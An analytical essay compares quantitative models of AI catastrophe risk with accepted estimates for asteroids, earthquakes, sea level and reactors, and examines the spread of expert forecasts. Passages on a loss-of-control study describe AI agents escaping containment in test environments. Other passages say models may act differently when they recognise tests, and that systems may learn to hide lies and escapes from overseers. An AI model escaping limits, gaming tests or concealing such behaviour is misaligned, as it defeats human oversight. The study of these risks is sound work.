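Models of when powerful AI will arrive can draw on more data. The best known is the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra published at Open Philanthropy in 2020. It uses estimates of how much computation the human brain performs to estimate how much is needed to train an AI system of similar ability. It then projects when a developer could afford that much, using trends in hardware prices, software efficiency and spending. Growiec and Prettner report 2040 as the model's date for AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. They give 2033 for a model by the research group Epoch AI that estimates the computation needed from how language models improve as they grow.

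Estimates of the brain's computation are very rough. One, based on the activity of neurons and synapses, ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. This uncertainty affects the forecast date less than it might seem, because computation has been growing exponentially. If the largest training runs grow tenfold every two years, a ten-thousandfold error moves the date by only eight years. The assumption that an AI system needs about as much computation as a brain is a bigger weakness, and better measurements of the brain would not fix it.

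In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that these assumptions are far more tenuous than those in asteroid models, and that none of this addresses the loss of control. The second objection is stronger, and we can use Carlsmith's model to work out how much it matters. AI agents now break into real computer systems, and companies compete to sell them, so someone using his model today might put the first two steps close to 100%. With both at 100% and the rest unchanged, the product is 9.9%. Being certain that such systems will arrive would therefore less than double his original figure. The remaining uncertainty is about whether people can build them safely, and whether they could contain one that went wrong.

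### Models that use test results and incidents

Most of the quantitative risk models of 2025 and 2026 estimate damage from smaller disasters, especially cyberattacks, and use some measured inputs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts. They sorted the inputs into experiments, historical records and expert judgment, and found no settled way to combine them.

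A leading example is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In its application to cyberattacks, the expected damage depends on four quantities:

Yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The researchers set a baseline from historical data on attacks, then use scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks, to indicate what an AI model can do. Both inputs are measurements, but a test score does not show how many more attacks will succeed, so experts have to judge how much a model with a given score would help a criminal at each stage. The researchers also tried using language models in place of human experts. A computer draws many values from the resulting ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

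The critical part is the link between the score and the attack, which is a matter of judgement. Jackson and colleagues say that benchmarks can indicate whether a capability exists, but not how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Historical incident reports seldom record whether the attackers used AI, and as AI spreads through ordinary hacking, researchers will find it harder to tell what attacks would have looked like without it.

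Most of these models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all of them, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Assuming independence therefore makes the risk look lower, as it does in Bates's simulation.

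Some researchers have started to measure loss of control itself. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) resembles a method that medical statisticians use when a patient could die of any of several causes. An agent's attempt at a task can end in completion, a safe stop or an escape from the limits that people have set. To see how this works, suppose that these endings have constant hourly rates of *c*, *s* and *x*, which add up to *r*. In a run of *h* hours, the chance of an escape is then:

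*P*(escape) = (*x*/*r*) × (1 − *e*^(−*rh*))

At hourly rates of 0.2 for completion, 0.1 for a safe stop and 0.001 for escape, a run of up to 100 hours ends in escape about 0.3% of the time. If the task is impossible and the agent cannot stop safely, the first two rates are zero and the chance of escape rises to 9.5%. The escape rate is unchanged, but the agent has much more time to escape.

The recorded incidents are consistent with this. Developers blamed impossible tasks and the lack of a way to stop, and the environment meant to contain the agent failed in 20 of the 22 cases. However, many tests do not record the data the formula needs. About a third of the evaluations the study examined put safe stops in the same category as rule-breaking. The study describes its model as a measurement instrument, not a theory of why agents escape.

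An escape rate is the closest thing to a measured probability of losing control of AI. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a researcher also needs to know how often an escape leads to serious harm and how large the harm becomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a standard insurance tool, the compound Poisson process, in which disasters arrive at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each.

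Insurers estimate the frequency and size of losses from past claims, but there are none from an AI catastrophe. If experts cannot tell whether a $10 trillion disaster would happen once in 50 years or once in 5,000, the expected loss is somewhere between $2 billion and $200 billion a year. The formula is sound, but its result here depends entirely on the guessed frequency.

### Whether this is a deductive ground

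Narayanan and Kapoor asked for a model that a sceptic can rely on, like Sherlock Holmes's account of the jewel thief and the six busts. Carlsmith's chain has the same logical form, but nobody knows the equivalent of the number of busts. Models of AI catastrophe draw on good data on computing costs, hacking tests and escapes from test environments. But they have no equivalent of the physics that links small asteroid impacts to large ones, so their estimates of how hacking skill or an escape would lead to the end of human control are still judgments.

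Better data would not quickly remove this difficulty. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of AI catastrophe this way, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose. They suggest partial checks, such as testing single components or varying an input to see whether the result changes much. These checks can expose a bad model, but they can't show that a model's estimate of 5% is correct.

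The sceptics are therefore right that no current theory yields a reliable probability of AI extinction, but the models may still be useful to a government. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank three possible safeguards in the same order. An official choosing between safeguards may need only the ranking. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends tools that express uncertainty without probabilities, since experts with so little evidence often fall back on their best guesses.

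The models also help locate disagreements. In Bates's survey, the 14 self-described experts gave an average probability of 76% to the step in which misbehaving AI grows powerful enough to disempower humanity, compared with 57% among all respondents. On every other step, the two averages were within seven points. People who argue about whether the risk is 2% or 30% may agree about most of the steps and differ mainly about whether humans could contain the AI.

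Narayanan and Kapoor also need a view on that step, since they expect problems to emerge gradually and people to keep control of AI. Carlsmith also expected early warnings, which is one reason he gave his fourth step only 65%. But he warned that they might become rarer as systems improve, even if the systems are no safer. A developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies that people would detect. If escapes become less frequent over the next few years, the sceptics will probably conclude that developers are solving the problem, while Carlsmith's report gives a reason to suspect that systems have become better at concealing them. Neither side has a model that could distinguish between these explanations.

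## How much judgment goes into accepted scientific risk estimates

Experts' judgment enters into every estimate of risk, and some estimates that governments use contain a great deal of it. This is also true of the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with the guesses about AI in AI as Normal Technology, though the amount of judgment varies. They accept estimates for car accidents and for asteroid impacts, the only extinction risk they think anyone can calculate.

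### Car insurance

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers of a similar age in one city, and they made 500 claims last year. Chance alone will typically move next year's total by about 22, the square root of 500. That is less than 5%, so the insurer knows the claim rate for this group quite precisely.

An analyst still has to choose the group. Narrowing it to people who drive one model of car might leave 100 drivers and five claims, and chance typically moves a total of five by about 45%. Actuaries therefore average the narrow group's rate with the broad group's, giving the narrow group more weight the more claims it has. One traditional rule gives a group full weight once it has 1,082 claims, because the total will then fall within 5% of the expected figure nine times out of ten. People chose the 5% and the nine out of ten by convention, though a bad choice will show up in each year's claims.

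### Asteroid impacts

Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and extrapolate to large ones. Such a calculation can start from satellite records of fireballs, the flashes that small asteroids make when they hit the atmosphere. These records imply that an object at least 10 metres wide arrives about once every ten years, give or take a factor of two, according to *NEOMOD 2* (2023), which describes a model of near-Earth asteroids. Larger asteroids are rarer. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) mentions a curve on which the number of asteroids wider than *D* is proportional to *D*^(−2.354). A 1 km asteroid is 100 times as wide as a 10-metre one, so impacts of that size should be 100^2.354, or about 51,000, times as rare, which makes one about every 510,000 years.

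Astronomers can check this figure because the large asteroids already exist and telescopes can find them. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a later version of the same model, estimates that there are 830 near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide, plus or minus 60. Given their orbits, each has a roughly 1.9 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year. Multiplying the two gives one impact about every 630,000 years, and the published range is 570,000 to 660,000.

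The close match is partly luck. The 2011 paper also mentions a shallower curve, with an exponent of 1.87, which would put a 1 km impact every 55,000 years. It adds that there may be as few as a third as many medium-sized asteroids as a simple curve implies. *NEOMOD 3* also differs from the fireball records for small objects, with 10-metre impacts only once in 40 years. If astronomers had only fireball records, their estimate for large impacts would be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Researchers who extrapolate from small terrorist attacks to enormous ones face the same problem, because they cannot count the enormous ones in advance as astronomers can count large asteroids.

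Estimates of the impact rate have also held up well over time. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compares figures published since 1941 for asteroids over about 140 metres wide. They range from 1 to 50 in 100,000 a year. Yet Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate of 4.6 in 100,000 almost equals two of the most recent ones, although astronomers have since discovered more than 10,000 such objects. Nugent and colleagues also simulated five million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which implies a rate of about 9 in 100,000 a year for the real population. One more or one fewer hit would have changed that rate by a third.

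An extinction estimate also depends on how many people an impact would kill, and the evidence for that is much thinner. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that scientists can use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how much dust would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. But Mark Boslough, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, writes in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (2019) that "we simply do not know how big an asteroid must be" to destroy agriculture or end civilisation. The harm also depends on where the asteroid lands. One impact might start fires whose soot blocks the sun, while another of the same size might fall in a deep ocean and do little harm to the climate.

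According to Boslough, Clark Chapman and David Morrison produced the first full assessment of impact risk in 1994. They used observations of nuclear weapons to estimate the direct damage from smaller impacts. They assumed that any object larger than about 1.5 km would cause a global catastrophe and kill at least a quarter of humanity, and they combined the two parts into a single "kill curve". The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave 3 km as the best estimate of the threshold. Impacts of that size are about five times rarer than impacts of 1.5 km, so the choice of threshold alone changes the estimated risk of a global catastrophe about fivefold.

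NASA researchers Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues write in *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)* (2019) that the standard model of global effects is "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". They found that the most important assumption was the asteroid size at which global effects begin, and that these effects account for most of the long-term risk. Evidence from volcanoes, old craters and nuclear tests can guide the model, but Nugent and colleagues point out that the model is difficult to validate and that, unusually, researchers do not want more data.

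The guesswork about dust and harvests cannot raise the estimate without limit, though, because the risk of extinction from asteroids over 1 km wide cannot exceed the chance that one hits the Earth. That chance, which is based on measurements, is about one in 6,000 per century, or much less now that astronomers have found more than 90% of these asteroids and none of those is on course for the Earth.

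The ceiling covers only the physical effects. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, notes that risk studies leave out some human consequences, such as a government mistaking an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack. A fairly small asteroid could cause this mistake. People could also prevent an impact. As titotal observes, we can estimate how often a very large asteroid arrives but not whether humanity would manage to deflect it. NASA has tried deflection once, when its DART spacecraft hit an asteroid's moon about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by 2.6 millimetres per second.

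### Earthquakes

Seismologists have a similar curve. In most regions, each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, and about a century of instrument records shows how often the moderate ones happen. But engineers who design a nuclear power station want to know about shaking so strong that it comes only about once in 10,000 years. Geologists can extend the record by digging trenches across faults to date old ruptures. Experts have to judge the rest, including how large an earthquake a fault can produce and how quickly the shaking fades through the local rock.

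They organise these judgments in a logic tree, in which each uncertain question splits into branches and each branch gets a weight. Suppose experts give 60% weight to a fault producing at most magnitude 7, and 40% to a limit of 7.8. If the yearly chance of dangerous shaking is one in 10,000 with the first limit and five in 10,000 with the second, the weighted average is 2.6 in 10,000. A real tree may have thousands of combinations of branches. The weights are subjective probabilities, like the ones people give for AI extinction.

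For critical facilities, panels of specialists set the weights under formal rules. In influential guidelines published in 1997, an American committee asked panel members to represent the range of views that informed colleagues could defend, not just their own. In the most elaborate version of the process, the panels meet in a series of workshops and justify their weights to reviewers.

Even this procedure can fail at the extremes. A 1998 study for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, extended its estimates to shaking with a one in 100 million chance per year, for which the logic trees gave ground accelerations of about ten times gravity. Critics replied that the rock would break before it could transmit such shaking, and that much weaker shaking would have toppled nearby boulders that had stood precariously balanced for thousands of years. Underestimates have done more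 harm. In 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, in an area where official forecasts had expected at most a little over magnitude 8.

### Ice sheets and sea level

Satellites measure how much ice Greenland and Antarctica lose each year, and scientists understand the physics of melting well. It is harder to predict how fast the ice will slide or break into the sea as the world warms. Computer models disagree about this, and the satellite record covers only a few decades.

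In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and four colleagues published estimates from 22 experts they had gathered at workshops in the United States and Britain. For each of the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, the experts gave a low, a middle and a high value for the ice gained or lost through snowfall, melting and flow into the sea. They also judged how closely these processes were linked, while many models of AI risk ignore such links.

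Bamber's team weighted the experts' judgments using a method devised by Roger Cooke, a member of the team. Experts first give ranges as answers to questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know. Those whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as they should, without being too wide to be useful, get more weight, and others can get none.

If the world warms by 2°C, the combined estimate is that melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 26 cm by 2100, with a one in 20 chance of more than 81 cm. At 5°C, the figures are 51 cm and 178 cm. When smaller glaciers and the expansion of warmer water are included, the estimated chance of a total rise above 2 metres at 5°C is one in 20.

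The experts were tested on things that people had already measured, but their forecast was for 2100, and skill at one may not carry over completely to the other. An earlier study by Bamber and Willy Aspinall used a different check, asking experts the same question twice, two years apart, without letting them consult their first answers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that this check cannot distinguish experts who guess at random from experts who learned something in between.

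The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, drew partly on the 2019 study in its 2021 report. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, a figure it labelled "low confidence". The IPCC thus told governments that its estimate relied heavily on judgment.

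### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 an American study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. His team combined measured failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves with judgments about operators' mistakes and about single causes that disable several safeguards at once. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years in total, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five cores, or about one per 4,000 years. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen studied only two American plants. But at Fukushima the tsunami knocked out the backup generators of several reactors together, the kind of shared failure that engineers find hardest to estimate.

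### When the model might be wrong

Chappell distrusts very low estimates because the model behind them may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had already set out the same reasoning as a formula:

*P*(event) = *P*(event given model right) × *P*(model right) + *P*(event given model wrong) × *P*(model wrong)

Suppose scientists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their work has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times their figure.

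A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

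Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, for instance by creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists put this risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although any living observer would see that survival however large the danger was. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion, but nobody could have known that when the collider started.

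According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the risk of a black hole from the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, destroying the Earth was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure by itself. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments in case one fails, and they credit the CERN safety analysis with doing this. They also recommend testing a model by using it to predict smaller, more common disasters and comparing the predictions with what happens.

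Readers had objected that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. That reply does not apply to AI, for which there are plausible mechanisms.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same idea for the opposite purpose. They quote Bostrom as saying that errors in a first assessment must count towards the final probability, and that this factor "often dominates in low-probability, high-consequence risks". They conclude that following his advice requires guessing, because we can't use a model to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. They are right, but the same is true for colliders and asteroids. How much the guess matters depends on the case. In the table below,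 only the one in 600,000 for asteroids comes from measurement, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Estimate | If the model is right | Chance the model is wrong | If the model is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km hits this year | 1 in 600,000 | 10% | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 460,000 |
| AI extinction, from a reassuring model | 0.01% | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI extinction, from an alarming model | 20% | 50% | 5% | 12.5% |

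A one in ten chance of error barely changes the asteroid estimate, because craters on the Moon and Earth provide a separate record of impacts, which limits how wrong the rate could be. In the row for the reassuring model of AI, the result comes almost entirely from the guess of 5%. If the guess were 0.1% instead, the total would fall from 2.5% to about 0.06%.

Allowing for error can also lower an estimate, and it cuts the alarming one from 20% to 12.5%. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument reduce a very high probability just as they increase a very low one. Their reasoning is therefore a good answer to anyone who claims to have proved that AI extinction is almost impossible, but it doesn't support any particular figure, such as 10%.

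### A review of the methods

Beard and colleagues examined 66 sources that estimate the likelihood of human extinction or civilisational collapse, in 13 categories ranging from asteroids to extinction in general. Of these sources, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That included every source on AI, though the review appeared before Carlsmith's six-step model.

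They rated ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use, and value to policymakers. None scored well on all four. Adapting large scientific models, such as those for climate and asteroids, scored very low on ease of use but high on the rest. Individual opinion scored high only on ease of use. Having data did not guarantee agreement. Two estimates of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic differed more than ten-million-fold despite using the same simple model.

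Beard and colleagues still think researchers need probabilities to set priorities. They recommend wider use of structured elicitation, especially for AI, where most researchers had simply averaged survey answers. One popular version is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise. Beard and colleagues doubt that Cooke's weighting suits extinction risks, since nobody knows how success at predicting AI's next few milestones relates to success at predicting its distant future.

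*Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, introduces a reply by Seth Baum, the institute's director. Baum divides the problem into the chance that an event occurs and the chance that it is severe enough to destroy civilisation. For asteroids, the first estimate comes from telescope observations and the second largely from expert judgment, whereas for AI both come mostly from expert judgment.

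Baum also argues that easier methods generally give poorer results, and that a decision only sometimes requires a probability. For example, a government can fix a cheap, obvious fault in a warning system without one. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve both because much existing work was careless. For instance, few people who published their own estimates had taken the short training that makes most people better calibrated.

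### A difference of kind or of degree

Price and the sceptics both see a difference of degree between AI and better-understood risks. Price adds that analysts often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative opinions, and that there is no alternative when a decision has to be made. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this and still reject the AI estimates, because a government can reasonably trust estimates that meet some standard of reliability and distrust those that don't, even if the estimates differ only in degree.

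Critics of AI extinction estimates need a standard that those estimates fail and accepted scientific risk estimates pass. A ban on unsupported judgment would also exclude the threshold for asteroid catastrophes and the upper range of sea-level rise. A better standard is whether anything outside the experts' own opinions limits how wrong they can be. Insurers can check their estimates against next year's claims, and the balanced boulders of Nevada limit how strong past shaking could have been. Errors in sea-level estimates take longer to detect, but satellites will show within a few decades whether the ice is moving as fast as the high estimates require.

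AI extinction estimates do badly by this standard. Tests and incidents provide some information about current systems, but no measurement yet excludes a 0.01% risk or a 50% risk, and nothing sets an upper limit as the count of large asteroids does for impacts. The sceptics therefore have good grounds for treating these numbers differently, but without an upper limit they cannot call the risk small.

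Governments have acted on estimates that contained a lot of judgment. Boslough writes that Chapman and Morrison's kill curve led to the 1998 directive that NASA should find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide. Their threshold for a global catastrophe was largely an assumption, and the National Academies' later best estimate was twice as high. But the survey restricted nobody, and a mistaken threshold would have wasted little more than telescope time on asteroids too small to cause such a catastrophe.

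## What the spread of expert estimates shows

One way to check an estimate that rests mostly on judgment is to ask many people and see whether they agree. Researchers have done this several times since 2022, for AI extinction and for lesser AI catastrophes. The answers differ enormously, even among people with similar training who read the same briefing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a sign that the numbers are guesses. Whether they are right depends on why the answers differ, and some of the reasons have little to do with AI.

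### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasons. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by each of three dates.

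The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring on the long-run questions. Forecasters scored well if they correctly predicted other participants' answers. The idea is that careful people tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself.

| Median estimate of AI extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
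|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The medians leave out most of the disagreement. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

The individual answers, which the organisers published, are further apart still. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. Thorstad's 0.00002%, the lowest estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have been in the lowest tenth of this group's answers. The 29 AI experts were closer together on 2100, nearly all between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

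Some of this was carelessness. Participants later complained of teammates who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, which carelessness doesn't explain.

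### Surveys of AI researchers

The XPT had only a few dozen AI experts. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more, though much more briefly. In 2022 it surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of about 17%. In a similar survey in 2023, 2,778 replied, a rate of about 15%.

In both years, the median researcher put a 5% chance on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked instead about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so its probability should have been lower. Psychologists have long known that a specific story can seem more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

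Wording mattered at least as much in the 2023 survey's questions about dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

Low response rates also make it hard to know how many researchers share these views. Roughly 40% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but only 15% of those invited responded, so only about six of every 100 people invited are known to hold this view. The 85 who did not respond might agree with those who did, or might have ignored the email because they found the subject silly. Narayanan and Kapoor call this non-response bias a serious weakness and say policymakers should ignore surveys that simply poll researchers and publish the totals.

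In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part, but the survey is still useful for seeing which views go together. The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want more caution.

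In the sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on it.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. This idea, that systems with very different goals would all find power useful, is central to Carlsmith's argument. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample came mostly from a single fellowship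 programme.

### The expert panel since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy answer new questions every month, most of them about measurable things, such as the share of American working hours in which people use AI. Narayanan co-wrote the paper with Tetlock and others, which is consistent with his position, since he objects to forecasts of extinction and not to forecasts of milestones.

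In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September that the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The organisers also asked for estimates under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts with opposite views on the risk agreed that faster progress would increase it by leaving society less time to adapt.

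Such surveys are easy to misreport. An earlier LEAP question asked members to predict how many of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The average prediction was 23%. The organisers first published this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the report after readers objected in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The predicted share of panellists and the probability of the scenario can differ widely, because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and also certain that those people will be wrong.

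### What a hundredfold gap proves

Suppose two people estimate the probability of the same event, and the high estimate is 100 times the low one. Whatever the true probability is:

(high / true) × (true / low) = high / low = 100

If two people's estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more, because their errors must multiply to at least 100. In general, if two estimates differ by a factor of *R*, at least one is wrong by a factor of √*R* or more. The upper and lower quartiles of the XPT's AI experts, 12% and 0.25%, differ by a factor of 48, so at least one is wrong by a factor of about seven or more. At least one of the two most extreme superforecasters is wrong by a factor of more than 300,000.

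The spread of estimates shows that being an AI expert or a superforecaster does not by itself make someone's estimate reliable, but it doesn't show whose estimates are wrong. NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle that differed by a factor of a thousand, and the engineers' higher estimate was roughly right. An official who dismissed both because they disagreed would have ignored a good warning.

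The calculation also assumes that there is one correct probability. Two people with different information can reasonably give different estimates, as when one doctor has seen a patient's scan and another has not. Discussion should then make their estimates converge. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who begin with the same beliefs and reason perfectly cannot keep disagreeing about a probability once their estimates are common knowledge between them. The XPT's participants exchanged reasons for months and still disagreed, so they must have started from different beliefs or reasoned less than perfectly.

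Karger and colleagues favour imperfect reasoning as the explanation for the spread. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast for decades. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

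Agreement among forecasters would not prove that their estimates are right, even though disagreement proves that some are wrong. The XPT's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and some participants may have been reluctant to stray far from that figure. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that future forecasters can start from the XPT's own published medians. Reciprocal scoring gives them a reason to, because a well-known number is a good guess at what others will say. The spread of estimates could then narrow even if forecasters had learned nothing new about AI.

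### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread disappears once we compare like with like. These are all median answers from AI experts or researchers:

| Source | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 12% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
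| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The first two rows come from the same tournament, so the fourfold difference between them is due mainly to the different outcomes being forecast. The last row covers a much smaller disaster, and it is the only row where the superforecasters gave a higher figure (70%) than the experts. Many people who think AI is very unlikely to end humanity evidently expect it to do serious damage.

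Two studies can also seem to conflict when they are compatible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 15% chance of a single event causing that much financial damage, or 50 deaths, by 2031. The chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes would be above 85% if the risks were independent, but could be little more than 10% if they overlap completely, since one cyberattack could count under several headings. Losses from false information might also build up gradually, without the single event that the LEAP estimate requires.

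Another part of the spread comes from how people handle small numbers. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question used percentages. It was about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Percentages encourage answers between 1 and 99, while odds make it natural to write "one in a million". An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, since they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredth of the effect on the public would change estimates by a factor of 10,000.

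Who takes part also matters. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The XPT's AI experts put a 12% chance on an AI catastrophe by 2100, while LEAP's experts gave 5% four years later. The two panels contained different people, so selection could explain the gap, and the lower figure is not good evidence that experts had become less worried.

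Temperament may contribute too. In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If a forecaster's estimate came only from facts about AI, we would not expect it to predict their view of nuclear war so well. But the pattern could also arise because some forecasters doubt that governments can handle a crisis, which is a reason to worry about all three risks.

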